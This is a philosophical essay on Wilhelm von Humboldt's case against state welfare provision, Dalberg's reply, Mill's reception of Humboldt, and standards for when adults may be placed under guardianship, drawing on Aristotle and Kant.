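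Aristotle and Humboldt both put activity above possession. Aristotle takes happiness to be the exercise of virtue, not merely having it. Humboldt says that a conqueror enjoys the victory more than the land, and that the labourer who tends a garden may own it in a truer sense than the idler who enjoys it. They differ a little, because Humboldt prefers the pursuit, while Aristotle says earlier in the chapter Humboldt quotes that people who already know spend their time more pleasantly than people who are still inquiring.

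Humboldt also wants self-formation for the labourers whom Aristotle left out of his best city. In chapter III he criticises Greek philosophers, without naming any, for thinking manual work degrades people and for defending slavery so that others could develop fully. He replies that any occupation can ennoble a person who does it for its own sake, and that all peasants and craftsmen might become artists in this sense.

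The largest difference is over politics. Humboldt opens his book by separating two questions, who should govern and how far government should reach. He says almost everyone has worked on the first, but it is only a means to settling the second. He grants that ruling is attractive because it is a real activity, while freedom is only the possibility of many activities. In chapter VI he adds that the ancients accepted restrictions on their private lives partly because they got the activity of sharing in government in exchange. Most of his contemporaries lived under monarchs and would get nothing in exchange.

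Aristotle wanted the city to educate all its citizens in common and to fit them to its constitution. Humboldt thinks the roles of human being and citizen should coincide as far as possible, but only if the citizen's role demands so little that people can keep their natural shape. Merging them does harm once "the man is sacrificed to the citizen", as the German can be translated, because people then lose what they joined a state to protect. He wants people to form themselves first, as freely as possible, and then enter the state, so that its constitution is tested against them.

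Humboldt even sees an advantage in monarchies because politics takes up less of people's strength there than in republics. If a king kept the peace and left everything else to his subjects, they would lack the practical wisdom that Aristotle reserves for people who rule, but on Humboldt's account nothing would hinder their Bildung.

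## Humboldt's case against state provision, and Dalberg's defence of it

Humboldt wrote his book partly to persuade a future ruler to keep the peace and leave everything else to his subjects, as few rulers of the time did. In February 1792 he moved to Erfurt, where Karl von Dalberg (1744–1817) governed on behalf of the Elector of Mainz and was due to succeed him. Dalberg had read a letter by Humboldt about the new French constitution in the *Berlinische Monatsschrift*, and within days he asked Humboldt to set down his ideas on the proper limits of the state. Eduard Cauer tells this story in his introduction to the 1851 edition, *Ideen zu einem Versuch, die Gränzen der Wirksamkeit des Staats zu bestimmen*. Humboldt finished the work in barely three months, hoping to convince Dalberg that a craving to govern does great harm. Dalberg read the manuscript alone and then went through it with Humboldt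 section by section, but he still wanted a much larger role for the state.

### Everything beyond security

In Chapter III of *The Sphere and Duties of Government*, the English translation of 1854, Humboldt argues that the state should not supply what he calls positive welfare. This covers every good a state might provide beyond security, which is protection against foreign enemies and against violations of rights by fellow citizens. Positive welfare includes poor laws, support for farming and trade, rules on currency and imports that aim to benefit the nation, and all measures against natural disasters, such as building dykes to protect fields from rivers. Humboldt's objection also applies when the state uses no force and only offers rewards or recommends a course of action.

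Humboldt gives seven reasons against state provision. Most concern its effects on the people who receive it, so they apply to honest and well-informed governments as well as to bad ones.

### Uniformity

Humboldt first objects that state provision makes people alike, however wise the government, because the same spirit of governing acts on everybody and produces similar effects. People also deal with the state where they would otherwise have dealt with one another. They therefore lose the variety that comes from many different people combining, which he considers the highest good society can offer. He thinks states even want this result, because they value ease and quiet, which are easiest to secure when individuals have little to disagree about.

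If a state built and ran every inn in the country on one good plan, with clean beds and fair prices, travellers would probably sleep better. But nobody would experiment with an unusual kind of inn that a few guests might love, and guests with complaints would write to a ministry instead of arguing with the landlady.

Someone might reply that a good bed matters more than an interesting inn. Humboldt says nobody has sunk so low as to prefer comfort to greatness for himself, and he suspects people who attribute this preference to others of wanting to turn them into machines. This is closer to an insult than an argument. Many people would choose comfort, and Humboldt's next complaint depends on people becoming comfortable with letting others act for them.

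### How help makes people weaker

The second harm is that provision weakens the nation's powers. Humboldt argues that people do little without enthusiasm, and that hardly anything arouses it as much as thinking of something as their own, now or in the future. But he thinks people regard what they do as their own more than what they possess, so the gardener may be a truer owner than the idler who enjoys the fruits.

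The idle owner can legally dismiss the gardener and dig up the roses. Humboldt's "truer" ownership concerns the place the garden has taken in the gardener's life. The gardener knows which bed floods in March and has plans for the wall. He owns the garden in this sense only while he makes some of the decisions. If a steward told him where to put every plant, it would stop being his, even if he did just as much digging.

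Humboldt then describes how people decline under frequent guidance. Suppose a government sends a competent inspector round the villages to advise farmers on when to sow and how to treat blight, without compelling anyone. A farmer who follows his advice for several years gets used to looking outside for help instead of trying things himself, and then willingly gives up what independence he has left. Humboldt's explanation is that the farmer is relieved to see someone else take over his worry about the harvest, and feels he is doing enough if he waits for instructions and carries them out.

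After that, the farmer's sense of responsibility becomes confused. He is no longer proud of a good harvest, because the inspector chose the date, and he feels less guilty about a bad one, because he can blame the inspector or the position the government has put him in. If he also suspects that the government has some other purpose, such as higher taxes, he comes to feel bound only by duties the state has expressly imposed. He counts every law he evades as a gain and avoids improving his own farm in case the state takes advantage of it.

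The farmer also becomes indifferent to his neighbours. If a barn burns down next door, he assumes that the authorities will deal with it. Humboldt thinks people help one another most when they feel they have nothing else to rely on, and he claims that this indifference eventually extends to a man's wife and children. People who live without state help get into trouble too, but struggling with it exercises their minds and makes the misfortune easier to bear. When a crisis comes that the inspector did not foresee, the farmer has neither the skill nor the habit of dealing with it himself, and he is bitter because he had counted on a rescue. Humboldt compares states that provide this kind of care to a doctor who feeds the disease and only postpones the patient's death.

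The early steps are plausible even if the government is good. People often feel relieved when they hand over a worry, and the better the inspector is, the safer it feels to hand it over. The step about hidden purposes requires distrust, so it would not apply to a government whose motives the farmer rightly trusted. The last step requires a government that sometimes fails.

Humboldt's evidence about neighbours is weaker. He says experience shows that oppressed classes that the government overlooks always have the closest ties. But those ties could come from having a common enemy just as easily as from lacking state help. He also gives no evidence that a man who leaves the authorities to help his neighbour will care less for his wife.

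Humboldt's main example of help that destroys sympathy is the poor laws. He asks whether we don't all despise the beggar who settles for food and care in an almshouse when he could look for someone who feels for him. The question is harsh, and it overlooks how the beggar would live without the almshouse. He would depend on his neighbours' moods, and Kant objected to subjects depending in this way on a ruler's kindness. An almshouse with fixed rules might leave the beggar more independent than a series of kind people would.

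### Why advice does harm too

The inspector only gives advice, so under Kant's argument from right he wrongs nobody. Humboldt still objects to him, because he thinks a state can hardly teach except by announcing the best course as the result of its own investigations. Whether the state then enforces that course by law, encourages it with rewards or simply argues for it, the farmer receives a finished answer.

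Humboldt thought that good teaching sets out all the possible solutions to prepare people to choose among them. Better still, it describes all the obstacles carefully and lets people find the solution themselves. The state can teach adults this way only by leaving them free, because freedom lets the obstacles arise and gives people the strength and skill to deal with them.

His rule needs some adjustment. A teacher who listed every known treatment for blight, including those that kill the crop, would not help the farmer much. The farmer also has to know what happened when other people tried them. Humboldt's preferred method allows for this, since a treatment's past failures are among the obstacles a teacher should describe.

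It is less clear why a state could not do the same. The inspector might bring a table of ten treatments, with results from fifty farms, and recommend none of them. Humboldt could say that farmers would look for the official favourite anyway, or that officials who have to show results will soon start recommending one. Both worries are reasonable, but they justify caution with official advice rather than a ban on it. Some choices also leave no time for study, as when a farmer's cattle are dying and he wants to know what to do that afternoon.

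### Work for its results

The third harm Humboldt identifies follows from his view that work ennobles people when they do it for its own sake. A state can only consider results and make rules to produce them. It therefore encourages people to regard what they do merely as a means, and he thinks this degrades them.

Humboldt's main example is marriage. States regulate it because they want a larger population and well-raised children. Humboldt concedes that a lasting union of one man and one woman is best for population growth, and that real love leads to the same arrangements as law and custom. But he objects that the law commands something that depends entirely on inclination, and that when the two conflict, the law drives people further from the conduct it prescribes. So he wants the state to withdraw from marriage altogether and leave it to the contracts that couples choose to make.

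Marriage suits Humboldt's argument because much of its value lies in the partners' wanting to be together. A spouse who stayed only because the law required it would give the other much less. But a dyke keeps the water out just as well if its builders thought only of their wages. The families living behind it have a strong interest in that result, even if, as Humboldt might say, the wages did nothing for the builders' characters.

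### Misfits, and some missing pages

Humboldt deals with the fourth harm in a single sentence. The state has to act on a mixed mass of individuals, so its general measures harm people whose cases they don't fit. For example, a sowing date that suits a valley farm will be wrong for one on a hill. Because this harm comes from applying general rules, a guardian who knew each farm might avoid it, even if the other harms remained.

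The fifth harm, that provision hinders individuality, is harder to assess because part of the argument is lost. Cauer explains that six sheets of the manuscript never came back from Schiller. The extract Schiller printed in his journal fills most of the gap, but about eleven or twelve printed pages were still missing in 1851, nearly all of them from this part of chapter III. Schiller also reworded what he printed, with changes that pleased Humboldt, so some of the surviving text before the gap may be partly Schiller's.

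After the gap, Humboldt describes how one person may properly influence another. You try to grasp what is most individual in the other person, and out of respect for it you only show yourself and let the other compare. A friend who keeps bees can influence you in this way without suggesting that you keep them. A state can't easily do this, because it has no character of its own to show and it aims at a particular outcome. Humboldt concludes that the state should not have the care of people's outward welfare except in cases of absolute necessity. He makes this exception here, but at the end of the chapter he allows no step beyond security.

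### Officials, and people as instruments

The sixth harm is the growth of administration. Humboldt had spent about a year in a Berlin court, and this part of the chapter seems to draw on that experience. He argues that every restriction has unforeseeable consequences, which call for further measures. He says that anyone with experience of high office knows how few measures are necessary in themselves and how many are necessary only because of earlier ones. The state then needs more revenue and closer supervision.

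Humboldt argues that state provision also harms the officials. Able people spend their lives on the symbols and formulas of things, and depend on the government more than on the nation. They gradually forget the purpose of their work and attend to its form. They then propose improvements that don't quite fit the purpose, and these require new departments. There are now more chances for error and embezzlement, so everything has to pass through as many hands as possible. Humboldt observes that the number of officials and records grows every decade while the subjects' liberty shrinks.

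This is his most practical objection, and it doesn't depend on his ideal of Bildung. Someone who cared only about comfort would also dislike paying for all those departments. But the objection supports a weaker conclusion than his others, because it counts against provision only when the administration costs more than the provision is worth.

Finally, Humboldt complains that a state that concentrates on welfare neglects people for things, and their powers for results. It comes to resemble a collection of living and lifeless instruments for producing enjoyment. He adds that it doesn't even produce the best enjoyment, since people feel the greatest joy when they use their powers to the full. They are also closest to misery then, but he thinks someone who knows real enjoyment can accept pain.

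Humboldt found this easier to say than many people would. He had married and withdrawn to an estate his wife brought him, and Cauer remarks that hardly anyone in modern times had suffered less from the obstacles to self-development that the book describes. Bentley (2021), in *Humboldt's State*, similarly complains that children whose parents could not pay for private schooling could not have reached the flourishing Humboldt wanted for them. Bentley goes too far in adding that class and women are absent from the book. Chapter III discusses peasants, craftsmen and beggars, and has several pages on women, whom Humboldt thought nearer than men to the ideal of human nature. But the point about schooling is a good one, because Humboldt himself held that people's powers need material to work on, and poor children would get less of it.

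### Must the land be well tilled?

Humboldt himself raises the most obvious objection, that it may matter more for the land to be well tilled than for the farmer to be as skilful as possible. People have to eat, and if the inspector's advice gives a better harvest, that may justify the farmer's loss of independence. This objection challenges the weight premise of the capacity argument.

Near the end of the chapter, Humboldt returns to the question of whether farming, industry and trade could flourish without the state's care. He says a proper answer would examine each with technical knowledge, which he admits he lacks. He doubts such a study is essential, though he thinks a historical one would be useful, and he offers general reflections instead.

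Humboldt says that people do any work better if they do it for its own sake, but they must be acting freely. The most energetic people would rather do nothing than work under compulsion. He adds that the sense of property grows with freedom, and that this sense produces our most vigorous activity. A free farmer should therefore till his land at least as well as one who follows instructions.

This answers the objection only if the farmer's problem is a lack of effort. He can love his land and still not know that the blight spreads from the barberry bushes in his hedge. Earlier in the chapter, Humboldt mentions that only the state can carry out experiments on a large enough scale for some sciences, and replies that more knowledge does not necessarily make people's minds nobler. That may be true, but it does not answer an objection about the harvest.

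Humboldt also concedes that progress might have been slower without the large, state-directed efforts of recent centuries. He says the fruit would still have ripened and would have been a richer blessing. But the delay would have harmed some people far more than others. A family that starved while farmers were still working out a remedy would not have lived to benefit from it.

Humboldt has a better reply, though he makes less of it. Land is there for the people who live from it, so a state that improves the fields by making the farmers less capable has confused the end with the means. If people have enough to eat, they could reasonably accept a somewhat smaller harvest in return for more capable farmers. This reply fails in a famine, because people who starve to death can't develop their powers. Humboldt half admits this when he says that his reasoning would be one-sided if it ignored the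 conditions people's powers need to operate at all.

Humboldt's method also makes it hard to settle how much provision is too much. He says it would help to weigh the benefits of state institutions against their harms, but that a complete and accurate balance may be impossible. He describes the harms in their purest form and grants that they vary with the degree and manner of the state's interference. Such general reasoning can show that provision tends to weaken people, but not that a particular grain store or dyke does more harm than good. He needs to show something like that to support his claim that *all* such institutions are harmful.

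### Why an association may build the dyke

Humboldt accepts that protection against floods and famines requires a single plan, but he thinks citizens can supply one by contract, without the state. For example, the farmers along a river could form an association, build a dyke and fine members who neglect it.

Humboldt argues that a voluntary association is less likely than a government to do damage, although its members also follow a common plan. People can make, change and dissolve an association much more freely, and they join it for a definite purpose, whereas a state binds them for future cases that nobody has specified. An association's power lasts only as long as it keeps to the original agreement, while a state's citizens forget in time what they first agreed to. A state also needs absolute power to provide security, and if it looks after welfare as well, it uses the same power there.

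The most important difference is consent. Humboldt argues that provision for people's welfare requires the agreement of every individual, so neither representatives nor a majority can decide on it. A farmer who disliked the state's dyke could escape it only by leaving the state, which in practice means leaving society. This objection is close to an argument from right, and it applies even if the dyke has no effect on anyone's character.

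Humboldt gives a similar answer to the objection that a state should be free to offer prizes or lend money because any rich individual may. Competitors can weaken a private person's influence, he can waste his fortune, and he eventually dies. He also lives among the people he is trying to influence, on much the same terms, so his interests are tied to theirs.

A dyke with a gap in it is useless, so if everyone must consent to building one, a single farmer in the middle can leave all the others exposed to flooding or name his price for joining. According to the summary of chapter X in Humboldt's table of contents, the state may not force people to perform positive acts, except in cases of necessary self-protection. That exception might allow the state to compel the farmer to join. But if it does, the state could also justify as protection much of what Humboldt excluded as positive welfare.

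The other difficulty is that associations can make their members passive too. A farmer might join a society whose experts tell him when to sow, and his powers would decline just as they did under the inspector. Humboldt says that people in large associations too easily become mere instruments, and he prefers small ones. He even welcomes the trouble of forming them, because people gain strength from it. So his case for associations makes most sense when the members run them. When they don't, he can say that they chose to join, but that choice doesn't protect their powers.

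### Dalberg's reply

Dalberg answered in 1793 with an anonymous pamphlet of 45 very small pages on the true limits of the state's activity. It came out before most of the book it criticised. Cauer found that almost every passage in it responds to some passage of Humboldt's, but he describes it as a string of disconnected and often clumsy remarks by a well-meaning man, with bits of Rousseau next to the maxims of Joseph II, the reforming Austrian emperor.

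Moggach takes Dalberg more seriously, calling him historically important but neglected. In a 2021 chapter with the same title as Humboldt's book, *The Limits of State Action*, Moggach describes the dispute as a clash between the Kantian school and the followers of Leibniz and Wolff. Dalberg follows Wolff in regarding the state as the agency that removes obstacles to a good life for individuals and society. But Dalberg and Humboldt both hold a revised version of Leibniz's philosophy, so their quarrel is not simply between someone who values human development and someone who values comfort.

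Dalberg supported Wolff's position with arguments about indolence and co-ordination, according to the description of Moggach's English edition, which the bookseller Akademika lists for March 2027. He thought that without broad state intervention and guidance, society stagnates and people can reach neither perfection nor happiness.

The argument from indolence is strongest if it starts from Humboldt's own premise that people develop their powers by exercising them. People who do nothing will not develop theirs, however free they are, and Kant named laziness as a cause of immaturity. If the state withdraws and the farmer sits idle, he gains nothing from his freedom. A ruler who gets him working and gives him a road to take his grain to market might do more for his powers than one who leaves him alone.

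The argument from co-ordination applies even if people aren't lazy. Energetic people can still fail to build a dyke, because each waits for the others or they build in different places. A central plan makes their efforts useful. It need not give anyone fewer chances to use their judgement. A road gives a farmer new decisions about what to sell and where, and it brings an innkeeper guests.

Humboldt has a good answer to Dalberg's point about indolence. The people whom Dalberg could observe had lived under close supervision all their lives, which may have made them passive. Some may also have been unwilling to work hard under compulsion, as Humboldt says the most energetic people are. But Humboldt couldn't point to a people who had grown up without guidance and were developing themselves. Even if Dalberg is right that some people need a push to start, they may not need a guide afterwards, just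 as a reluctant child whose teacher makes her start reading can choose her own books as an adult.

The argument from co-ordination is a stronger objection to Humboldt. His associations can handle some joint tasks, but they can't reliably handle those that require every neighbour's agreement. It seems right to let the state build things like dykes, provided it does not use them as a reason to take over people's other decisions. Humboldt's account of the farmer's decline still holds, because building a dyke doesn't require telling the farmer when to sow. His objection to choosing people's occupations for them also holds. Whether a woman keeps an inn or makes cabinets is not a problem of co-ordination, since a country can have enough inns without a central plan.

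A follower of Kant could accept this compromise. Moggach (2025), in *Foundational Arguments*, holds that Kantian premises can lead to Humboldt's minimal state but need not. Johann Gottlieb Fichte, another early follower of Kant, gave the state far more to do. Moggach explains that Fichte thought an economic system was unjust unless it guaranteed everyone the right to live decently from their own labour, which he defended as a condition of people's independence. Dalberg himself remained a reformer from above. He later ruled under Napoleon's protection and introduced French reforms in the Rhineland.

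### From Erfurt to *On Liberty*

Letters printed by Cauer show that Schiller had found a publisher for Humboldt's book by mid-January 1793, but that on 18 January Humboldt asked him to postpone it indefinitely. He wrote that some passages needed changes and others a complete rewriting, and that he lacked the mood and a few of the books he needed. On the same day, by Cauer's account, the French decided on the death of Louis XVI, and educated Germans soon turned against the Revolution and everything connected with it. Humboldt never went back to the revision, and he later became a minister. His translator, Joseph Coulthard, instead attributes the long delay in publication to the censors, the difficulty of finding a publisher and Humboldt's later duties.

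The manuscript turned up at Humboldt's former estate in Silesia. Cauer published an edition in 1851, Humboldt's brother Alexander included the text in the collected works in 1852, and Coulthard's English version followed in 1854. Coulthard told his readers that English institutions had been moving towards Humboldt's ideal gradually and by instinct.

John Stuart Mill was then developing the ideas of *On Liberty*, which he published in 1859. Its epigraph, taken from Coulthard's translation, is a sentence on the importance of human development in its richest diversity. In the chapter on individuality, Mill cites Humboldt's account of the end of man and the two conditions for reaching it. Bentley also finds in Humboldt the beginning of Mill's distinction between actions that concern only oneself and actions that affect others. He warns that readers in the 1850s easily mistook Humboldt's state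 for their own, although the governments of the 1790s were much less able to intervene in people's lives.

Mill accepted only part of Humboldt's theory. He shared Humboldt's fear that state schools would make people alike, but he wanted the law to require an education for every child and the state to help parents who could not pay for it. On marriage, he objected that a promise can lead other people to build their lives on it, so one partner's change of mind should not decide alone whether the marriage ends. He also thought a central government should collect the results of many local experiments and pass them on, roughly as the inspector with his table of ten treatments would have done.

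Mill nevertheless describes a version of Humboldt's second harm in the last pages of *On Liberty*. He argues that people should often do things for themselves even if officials would do them better, because the practice educates them. He does not object to a government that stimulates people's own efforts, but thinks the harm begins when it replaces those efforts with its own.

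## Who may be placed under a guardian, and for how long

Mill and Humboldt were concerned about guardianship over adults who could act for themselves. Nobody thinks a two-year-old should do without a guardian, and Aristotle, Kant and Humboldt all accept guardianship for some people. They therefore need a standard for who should have a guardian, and a loose one would allow the fatherly ruler whom Kant and Humboldt opposed.

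### Children and people without the use of reason

In chapter XIV of *The Sphere and Duties of Government*, Humboldt says that all his principles presuppose people with the full use of a mature understanding. Children don't yet have it, and some adults lack almost all use of their reason. These people need someone to look after their physical and moral welfare as well as protect them from others, and Humboldt refuses to let the state provide that kind of care for anyone else. He uses bodily growth as the sign of maturity, which he admits is inexact, but he thinks there is no other valid test for people in general.

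Parents are their children's natural guardians, and Humboldt derives parents' rights from a duty to raise their children until they can choose a plan of life for themselves. Parents may restrict a child's freedom for the sake of the child's development or to keep family life going, but only while the training lasts. They may never force a child into anything whose immediate consequences reach beyond that period, and Humboldt's examples are marriage and a career. Under this rule, nobody could rightly have bound the woman at the cabinetmaker's to the trade for life, even when she was ten.

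In Humboldt's view, the state sets the age of majority and checks that parents don't exceed their rights. He would not make parents report regularly, because he trusts their affection. Guardians who replace dead parents are less close to the child, so he thinks they may have to report regularly on how they carry out their duties. The state should also cancel bargains that are likely to harm a minor and punish adults who took advantage of the minor's inexperience. He wants majority to come in stages because some actions need more judgement than others, so a girl might control her wages at fourteen and her inheritance at twenty.

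For adults who seem to have lost their reason, Humboldt requires a medical inquiry supervised by a magistrate, and then a formal declaration. Even then, they lose only the exercise of their rights, not the rights themselves, because their reason may return. In all these cases the guardian is supposed to work towards ending the guardianship, and someone else decides when it ends.

### A threshold or a comparison

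Humboldt's standard is a threshold based on whether a person can run their own life. Someone could instead compare how well the person runs it with how well anybody else would. The two standards often lead to the same conclusion about small children, but to different conclusions about most adults.

Suppose the woman has her inn after all. She pays her debts, keeps passable accounts and has stopped buying from a brewer who cheated her, so she is well above any sensible threshold. Then a guardian arrives who would choose better suppliers and set better prices. His skill has no bearing on whether she needs a guardian under the threshold standard, but a standard that compares her with him would make her a ward on the day he arrives, although nothing about her has changed.

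If guardianship depended on comparing a ward with her guardian, it might never end, because she could improve for twenty years and remain a ward if he improved as quickly. He might also become the ward of someone wiser, and a man of fifty might become the ward of his brilliant daughter. Under the law of guardianship, however, Erfurt's guardians had to hand over the property when their wards grew up, even though an experienced guardian must often have managed it better than his former ward would. A comparison would make every adult the ward of a superintelligence, while a fixed threshold would add no new wards.

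A defender of the comparison can ask why we should settle for "good enough" when someone's welfare is at stake. One reply is that the guardian's better judgement is a reason to ask for his advice, and the woman can take his advice about brewers without giving him the inn. Another reply, from the capacity argument, is that people benefit from making a choice when they can see what came of it and choose better next time. A baby who reaches for the fire can't yet do this and only gets hurt. On this view, the threshold is the point at which people begin to learn from their own decisions. This is also a good reason for Humboldt's stages.

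The threshold has a weakness, though, because how much understanding a person needs depends on the world they live in. Humboldt lets the age of majority vary with the maturity that people's circumstances require. If keeping an inn came to require a knowledge of chemistry and tax law, many competent innkeepers would fall below the threshold without becoming any less able. A guardian could therefore turn adults into wards by making ordinary life complicated enough. To prevent this, we would have to count someone as able to run her life if she can run it with help that she chooses and can dismiss.

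Courts can also apply a threshold badly. In a note to Chapter 3 of *On Liberty*, Mill complains about the evidence on which English courts declared people unfit to manage their affairs. Lawyers pried into the details of a person's daily life and gave the jury anything that looked out of the ordinary as proof of insanity. If a jury accepts such proof, people can lose control of their property for being unusual, even when they manage it well.

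### Aristotle's exclusions

Aristotle justified the rule of a godlike king by comparing him with his subjects, who could have managed without him. His argument for ruling slaves was closer to a threshold test of their ability to deliberate. In Book I of the *Politics*, he says that a natural slave cannot deliberate at all, that a child's ability to do so is undeveloped, and that a woman has the ability but it lacks authority.

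A slave's master isn't strictly a guardian, because he rules mainly for his own benefit, although Aristotle claims that natural masters and natural slaves have the same interests. Even if we treat the passage as a case for guardianship, it would apply only to people who cannot deliberate, and Aristotle's own advice suggests that actual slaves could. In Book VII he recommends offering slaves freedom as a reward for their work. Freedom would be a strange reward for people who could not run their own lives, and only someone who can think about the future will work for years to earn it.

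Aristotle argues differently about labourers. In III.5 he says that nobody can practise virtue while living the life of a mechanic or labourer, so the best city will not make them citizens. He also cites a Theban law that barred men from office until they had been retired from business for ten years. If ten years away from business can cure the problem, it comes from the work, not the man. The best city depends on work that leaves labourers no leisure, then refuses them office because they lack the virtue that requires leisure. Aristotle also holds that people learn to rule by practice, and he expects a future general to begin by commanding a company. The same principle would support giving labourers some leisure and a minor office.

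His remark about women is harder to assess, because he doesn't say what their deliberation lacks authority over. If he means that a woman's judgement cannot govern her own feelings, he needs evidence, which the passage doesn't give. If he means that men don't act on her judgement, that is a fact about the men. In III.4 he gives husbands the task of acquiring the household's goods and wives the task of preserving them, and a wife has to deliberate quite well to make a harvest last until the next one.

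### Kant's passive citizens

Kant denied apprentices and women the vote, but they aren't wards in the full sense, since they keep their freedom and equality under the law. He calls them passive citizens. *Kant on Civil Self-Sufficiency* (Davies, 2023) quotes his list, which also includes domestic servants and minors. Kant also counts a private tutor as passive and a schoolteacher as active. He draws the same distinction between a travelling blacksmith in India, who works in his customers' houses, and a European blacksmith who sells finished goods to the public.

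Davies argues that the passive citizens in Kant's examples are those who depend for their survival on the authority of a private person. Civil servants also take orders, but they count as active because their orders come from the state. An inability to judge explains these examples poorly, since a private tutor understands taxes no better after he takes a post at a school. Poverty alone doesn't explain them either, because a good blacksmith in India might have more customers than he could serve.

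Davies tests three justifications for denying such people a vote: that they lack the capacity, that they lack liberty, and that they might use it corruptly. Davies finds the third strongest, because a servant might vote as his master wishes, but concludes that even this doesn't justify the exclusions. That seems right. A secret ballot would remove much of the danger without taking away anyone's vote, and a master who wants to use the law for his own profit is also a danger.

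Kant says that anyone must be able to work their way up from passive to active citizenship. A tutor can look for a post at a school, but a woman has no such route if the list excludes *all* women from active citizenship. Davies argues that the criterion of independence doesn't itself exclude them. An unmarried woman who made and sold wigs from her own shop would meet it as well as any man.

Kant's reasons for treating women as immature are no clearer. Schulting cites a lecture in which Kant says that children *cannot* use their own understanding unaided, but that women *may not* use theirs. This suggests that women are forbidden to use their understanding rather than naturally incapable of it, as children are. In the *Anthropology*, Kant jokes that women have enough of a mouth to represent themselves and their husbands in court, so that one might call them over-mature. He also wrote with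 great deference to the Russian empress Elisabeth, who then ruled Königsberg, because he wanted a professorship.

Schulting concludes that Kant was describing women's position in his society, not defending it as natural, and that his principles require their emancipation. The principles probably do require it, but Schulting is too generous to Kant. In the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant says that a husband's authority is compatible with the couple's natural equality if it rests on his natural superiority in promoting the household's common interest. Because this standard compares the spouses, it would put a wife under her husband's direction for being a somewhat worse manager than he is, and it should also put many husbands under their wives' direction.

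Schulting also holds that women remain responsible for leaving their immaturity, even if society imposed it. This may be true of thinking for oneself, which a woman could do in private, but it can't be true of her legal position, because courage would not have let her plead her own case if the court refused to hear her.

### Incapacity that exclusion produces

A Prussian wife might never have signed a contract or spoken to a judge, because her husband did both for her. If he died and a supplier sued, she might handle the case badly, and her neighbours might conclude that women need someone to represent them. But a man who had spent thirty years without signing anything would probably do no better. The guardianship would have produced the incompetence that people then use to defend it, as in the cycle of immaturity that Kant described in 1784.

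This doesn't show that every claim of incapacity is false. A newborn is helpless before anyone has had time to make it so. To find out whether a group needs guardians, we should look at members who have had the chance to decide for themselves, such as a widow who has run her husband's workshop for five years. Her first year would be poor evidence, because beginners make mistakes whatever their abilities.

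### Ripening for freedom

Rulers have often argued that people should eventually be free but aren't ready yet. Humboldt answers this argument in chapter XVI of *The Sphere and Duties of Government*.

1. People can be incapable of freedom only because they lack moral and intellectual power.
2. The only way to remedy the lack is to increase that power.
3. Power increases only when people exercise it.
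4. To exercise it they need freedom, which awakens their own activity.

Conclusion: nothing makes people ripe for freedom as much as freedom itself.

In the third step, Humboldt uses the exercise premise again, this time against the excuse that wards are not yet ready to be freed. A guardian who waits for his wards to become capable before he frees them withholds the freedom that would make them capable.

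The argument is good, but it shows less than it may seem to. In the first step, Humboldt overlooks that a capable people might still fail at self-government if a hostile army stood at the border or if nobody had told them the state of the treasury. The fourth step shows only that people need *some* freedom, just as a child can learn to swim in shallow water without starting in the sea. So the argument rules out keeping people entirely unfree until they are ready, but it allows giving them freedom in stages, as Humboldt recommends for minors.

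Kant makes nearly the same argument in a footnote in *Religion within the Limits of Bare Reason* (1793). Humboldt had finished his manuscript the year before, so he can't have taken the argument from that footnote. Kant has heard intelligent people say that a nation working towards legal freedom, or a landowner's serfs, are not ripe for freedom, and that mankind in general is not ripe for freedom of belief. He replies that on this assumption freedom will never come, because people can ripen for it only if they are already free.

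Kant is franker than Humboldt about the hardships of freedom. People's first attempts to use it will be crude, he says, and they will usually be in more difficulty and danger than when they lived under others' orders but also under their care. A freed serf may go hungry in a winter when his lord would have fed him. Kant thinks people have to put up with this, because they learn to use their reason only through their own efforts.

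Kant does not object when circumstances force rulers to put off freedom, even for a very long time. He objects to the principle that people who have once been subject to others are unfit for freedom, and that their masters may therefore keep them from it forever. He says that adopting this principle usurps the prerogatives of God, who created human beings for freedom.

The serf may find it hard to tell a long delay from a permanent refusal. But a ruler who is really waiting for circumstances to change should be able to say which ones, and how they would have to change. If he can only repeat that his subjects aren't ready, while allowing them nothing that would prepare them, he is acting on the principle Kant condemns, whether or not he admits it.

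### Bonds that people do not feel

Humboldt argues that freedom ripens people for freedom, but he says a reforming ruler should leave established restrictions in place until people show by unmistakable signs that they feel them as bonds and are ripe for more freedom in that respect. The ruler must then remove those restrictions immediately. Meanwhile, he must use every possible means to make people ripe for freedom, which Humboldt calls the ruler's most important duty.

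Humboldt's reason for waiting is that an arrangement that cripples people in one way can give them something to live for in another. Even the humblest workers in a great structure of power may take pride in belonging to something that will outlast them. If a reformer demolishes that structure and tells them to live for themselves, they may sink into inaction. He also thinks people shaped by an old order will reproduce it inside any new one forced on them.

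A lord, for example, might decide when his villagers sow and whom they marry. They resent asking his permission to marry but have never thought about the sowing date. Humboldt would abolish the marriage requirement at once and let the lord keep setting the sowing date for now. He says that loosening a bond people don't feel doesn't really give them freedom. But he insists that nobody is unaware of *all* his bonds, so reform can always begin somewhere. As the villagers get used to making their own decisions about marriage, they may start to question the lord's control over sowing.

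The people whom guardianship has weakened most may complain least. Humboldt answers that continued pressure makes even a passive man feel his constraint more keenly, though it weakens his powers. This may be true under a harsh master, but a kind and competent guardian exerts very little pressure, so his wards could go a long time without noticing anything to object to. The duty to ripen wards for freedom therefore matters most under a kind and competent guardian, because they have the least reason to ask for it.

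### Who judges ripeness?

Humboldt leaves it to the statesman to judge whether a new freedom would have its proper effects. To do this, the statesman must form complete pictures of the theory and of the actual state of things, and compare them. Humboldt grants that it may be hard to recognise when the feeling of freedom is awakening. He says that no rules can help, and that recognising it is "the work of genius alone".

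This sits oddly with chapter XIV, which gives a man suspected of madness doctors, a magistrate and the presumption that he may recover, and gives a minor a date when guardianship ends. A whole people has to rely on the insight of its ruler, who has the most to lose if he finds them ripe for freedom. Humboldt tries to limit the ruler's discretion by making the state a spectator that acts only when the citizens' own behaviour shows that it must. But somebody still has to interpret that behaviour, and a ruler may see childish impatience in a petition that its signers consider a sign of maturity.

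Chapter XIV suggests a better arrangement, though Humboldt doesn't propose it. The ruler could announce in advance when each restriction will lapse, and somebody independent of him could decide whether an extension is justified. Fixed dates would free some people too early and others too late. But even a guardian who sincerely meant to withdraw, as a superintelligent tutor might, can overestimate how much others still need him, and a date limits how long they have to wait for him to notice his mistake.

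### Humboldt in office

In 1792 Humboldt argued that public education lay wholly outside the limits of the state, but in 1809 he took charge of it in Prussia. In *Philosopher of Freedom*, Doering (2004), who directed a liberal foundation's institute, argues that Humboldt remained consistent. He sees in the reforms the gradual method that Humboldt had recommended in 1792. Humboldt could not take the universities out of the state's hands, but he gave them independence in teaching and research. He wanted to close the schools reserved for nobles. He left home schooling legal and still thought that people got most of their education outside school.

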